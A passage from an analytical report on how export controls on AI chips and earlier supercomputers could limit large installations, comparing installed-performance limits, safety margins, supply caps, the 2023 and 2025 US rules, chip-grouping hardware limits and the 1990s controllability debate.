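That threshold allows 67 servers, so the operator would need a licence for its second order. A dishonest operator that stopped at 67 would have to add 28 more to pass 12,000,000 TPP, an increase of about 42 per cent. Officials are much more likely to notice 28 new servers than one. However, every honest operator with 68 to 94 servers would need a licence for an installation that worries nobody.

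Officials can reduce this burden by asking for a notice instead of a licence. The October 2023 rule did so for certain chips just below the main threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

A supply cap counts everything that sellers deliver to one customer over time. With a cap of 12,000,000 TPP, the operator would need a licence for its third order, and the evidence would come from sales records instead of the building. Officials would have to recognise orders from the same customer under different company names, and they could miss second-hand chips. The total also wouldn't fall when the operator scrapped servers, unless the rule gave credit for proven disposals. If the operator had scrapped 30 old servers before the third order, that order would leave it with only 70 running but still take it over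 the cap.

| Design | First order to need a licence | What officials must detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed performance | Third | One extra server, long after the first delivery | Repeated checks of the site |
| Attainable performance | First | False claims about capacity, new buildings and links | Licences for buyers who would never expand |
| Safety margin of 1.4 | Second | Growth of about 42 per cent | Licences or notices for smaller installations |
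| Supply cap | Third | Hidden links between customers, second-hand purchases | Records of every sale and disposal |

Any fixed number also becomes outdated as chips improve. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured indexing them, though it did not represent the main panel's views. Sandia National Laboratory later suggested that every six months officials identify the US processors that had entered mass production, then set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. Some upgrades that were unlawful one year would become lawful the next, and inspectors could ignore them. But a US official told GAO that the approach was flawed because it was not based on national-security interests.

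### What the October 2023 rule changed

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test that had let the A800 and H800 escape export controls. The change also extended the controls to Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300, according to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

A limit on processing power alone would have left an obvious way around it. A manufacturer could divide the H100's design into four separate chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, and a buyer could connect them again. Each chip would be below the 4,800 threshold. Performance density closes this route, because each quarter would also have a quarter of the area:

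3,956 ÷ 203.5 ≈ 19.4

That is far above the density limit of 5.92. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, is a real example. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but its area is about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6. That puts it in the main controlled class. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule caught such a weak chip, and noted that a manufacturer could not lower the density by adding blank silicon, because the rule accounts for it.

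The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten chips that each had a tenth of the H100's performance would escape it, because each would have a TPP of 1,582. This design is probably unattractive, since every chip would need its own package, memory and connections.

A larger gap was that the rule did not limit memory speed or link speed. Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China that was both lawful and useful, but weeks later the same research group was reporting on the H20. That chip has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The less strictly controlled second class started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had moved from just below the old threshold to just below the new margin, and the H20 still had fast memory and full-speed links. The Bureau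 of Industry and Security did set a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second for the case-by-case reviews that began in January 2026.

The 2023 rule still allowed a buyer to install any number of permitted chips. But weaker chips make a large installation easier to notice. An operator would need 5,068 H20s, or 634 eight-chip servers, to pass 12,000,000 TPP, compared with 95 H100 servers.

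### A yearly allowance for each customer

The AI Diffusion Rule nearly put a supply cap into practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have let most customers outside Country Group D:5 and Macau receive up to 26,900,000 TPP, equivalent to 1,699 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. This exception was officially called Low Processing Performance (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

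The customer had to certify that it would follow the terms, and BIS had to receive the certification within 30 days of the export, according to JD Supra. The customer also had to tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum. Any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more required advance notice. Twenty-five eight-chip H100 servers would have been just below that figure, so a customer could have taken its whole allowance in nine shipments without giving advance notice. Unlike the 1998 notices, however, the allowance was cumulative across shipments.

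A yearly allowance limits how fast an installation grows but not how large it becomes. A customer that used its full allowance three years in a row could lawfully have about 5,100 H100s. The operator in the example would never have come near the maximum, even though its third order takes it past the November 2026 limit. Officials would mainly have had to detect customers that used several companies to claim several allowances.

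Nobody knows how well this would have worked. The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

BIS's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips sets a different kind of supply cap. A product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States. Officials can check this from the seller's records without entering a data centre, but the cap does not stop a single installation from growing.

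### Hardware that is hard to enlarge

A limit on attainable performance is much easier to apply if the hardware is hard to expand. In 1998 GAO recommended that the government study physical modifications to block upgrades of computers bound for tier 3 countries. It had found no earlier government review of such options.

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), by a group of American and Russian computer specialists, described a way to limit upgrades to machines built from transputers, British microprocessors with built-in communication links. Manufacturers could put up to 32 transputers on one board and connect several boards. Disabling the links inside each chip was impractical, but a manufacturer could end the links before the board's edge connector, so that the processors on that board could work together but not with those on other boards.

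The engineering cost would have been modest. One leading vendor already designed its boards with commercial software and paid other companies to make them, so it would mainly have needed a special version of the boards. The idea was technically ready in 1994, but it had a serious weakness: a buyer could have bought the chips separately and had unrestricted boards made locally. Manufacturers had produced more than a million transputers, and Russian factories could make ordinary boards for them.

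Cutting the links at the edge of a modern server's circuit board would be similarly weak if the owner could install standard network cards.

Recent proposals build the limit into the chip. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described an approach called a "fixed set". Each chip would belong to a permanent group and exchange data at full speed with the other members, but only slowly with chips outside the group.

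Suppose the operator's H100s came in groups of 32, or four servers. The first 60 servers would form 15 groups, and the next 40 would add ten more. The total would still rise to 12,659,200 TPP and pass the November limit. But no more than 32 chips could train a model together at full speed, so the upgrade would be worth much less to a customer training a large model. The upgrade would keep almost all its value for a customer answering users' questions with a model that fits within one group.

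The limit works only if it covers every route data can take out of the chip. If it covered only the direct links between chips, data could still travel through the server and its network cards. Slowing that route too would delay ordinary tasks such as loading data. Skilled engineers could also recover some of the lost performance, as DeepSeek did with the H800.

Repairs create another problem. At the replacement rate found at the US supercomputing centre, an operator with 480 chips would replace about two a year, and someone would have to admit each new chip to an existing group. An attacker who gained control of that process could use it to enlarge a group.

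No manufacturer is publicly known to sell a data-centre chip with such a limit. A firmware version might be fairly quick to develop, because the H100 probably already has the necessary protection against altered software. It would probably cost more than location-checking firmware, which is estimated at under $1 million, because a group limit would be more complex. A version built into the circuits would require a new chip and, like secure usage meters, would probably take several years to develop and become widespread.

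### The controllability dispute

All these designs assume that officials can control the hardware. In 1995 *Building on the Basics* argued that they could not control hardware below a certain level of performance. The study considered six factors: a computer's power, its size, how easily owners could upgrade it, how many units the manufacturer sold, whether it sold through dealers, and the price of the smallest version. It held that officials could no longer control a model after about two years on open sale, partly because owners replaced their machines and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones.

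In a 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues proposed a simpler rule under which governments would greatly reduce controls on a technology once manufacturers had sold 100,000 units, unless there were compelling reasons not to.

GAO replied in 1998 that the case for raising the thresholds lacked evidence. The 1995 study had not calculated the cost of tracking the computers, and it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the licence level for military buyers in tier 3 countries at 2,000 MTOPS, even though the study had described all computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable. GAO wanted actual data, estimates of enforcement costs and a comparison of the alternatives.

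The Commerce Department replied that GAO's question, whether foreign companies sold equivalent computers, reflected an outdated "Cold War concept." It argued that in open markets the relevant measure was how widely computers were available from any source. It also said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO asked for the research behind this claim and received none.

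GAO's criticism showed only that the government had not proved its case. By December 2000 GAO itself was calling the controls ineffective. Clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence limit for countries such as China was 28,000. But GAO also found the President's reasons for raising the limits inadequate, because they included no assessment of how the newly released computers would affect national security.

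These two findings can both be true, because a limit on single machines could still hinder buyers whose work did not suit a cluster. Clusters of ordinary parts performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers.

The two sides were closer on upgrades than the dispute suggests. In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer discussed reviewing each computer at its highest attainable performance, and GAO thought this change would make such computers "controllable again".

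### Cost and lost sales

The 1995 study argued that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would unreasonably burden an important part of the computer industry. The licence figures give this some support. In fiscal 1995 the Commerce Department approved 395 applications to export high-performance computers and refused only one, although applicants withdrew others. After the government relaxed the controls, approvals fell to 42 in fiscal 1997.

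A limit based on the performance a computer could reach after expansion would have brought back much of that paperwork. About 58 per cent of the 3,967 high-performance computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 3,000 MTOPS, and buyers could have expanded many of them.

The lost-sales argument was weaker. Only 220 of those computers, or 5.5 per cent, went to tier 3 countries. A strict rule for those countries would have affected a small part of the market, though Goodman and colleagues expected the main economic gains to come from selling large numbers of cheaper machines. A competitor can also take a sale only if it can supply the computer. GAO found just three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries.

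### Which arguments apply to AI chips?

Several of the 1995 factors apply at least as strongly to AI chips, which are small, pass through many resellers and are designed to work together. Manufacturers have also sold about 20 million of them, 200 times the 100,000 units in the 1994 rule, so under that rule most controls should already have been lifted.

But investigators could trace most of those chips to their owners, mainly because a few large companies buy so many. When ownership is this concentrated, the number of chips sold is a poor measure of how easily they can be controlled, though it is more reliable for the remaining chips, which are the most useful for a covert upgrade.

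The supply of parts differs more between the 1990s and today. In the 1990s a buyer could build a cluster from computers that dozens of companies sold. Goodman and colleagues considered custom components easier to control because fewer manufacturers made them and buyers could not easily substitute others. Leading AI chips are mass-produced, but they are easier to control for some of the same reasons. Few companies can design them, and fewer still can make the processors and high-bandwidth memory. The claim that controls fail once parts are small, common and easy to combine applies only partly, because the best parts come mostly from a few supply chains.

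Industry's argument about lost sales is stronger now. Nvidia had $9 billion of annual sales to China before the 2023 rule, and it now faces a serious Chinese competitor in Huawei. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that Huawei's Ascend 910, a chip from 2019, already exceeded the new US limits. They expected its successor to beat anything Nvidia could lawfully sell in China.

A wide safety margin or a strict limit on attainable performance could push more buyers towards Huawei, and US officials would then know less about their installations. This risk is smallest for large installations of the most advanced chips, because buyers have the fewest alternatives there. For weaker chips, requiring a notice would give officials some of the same information with less risk of losing the sale.
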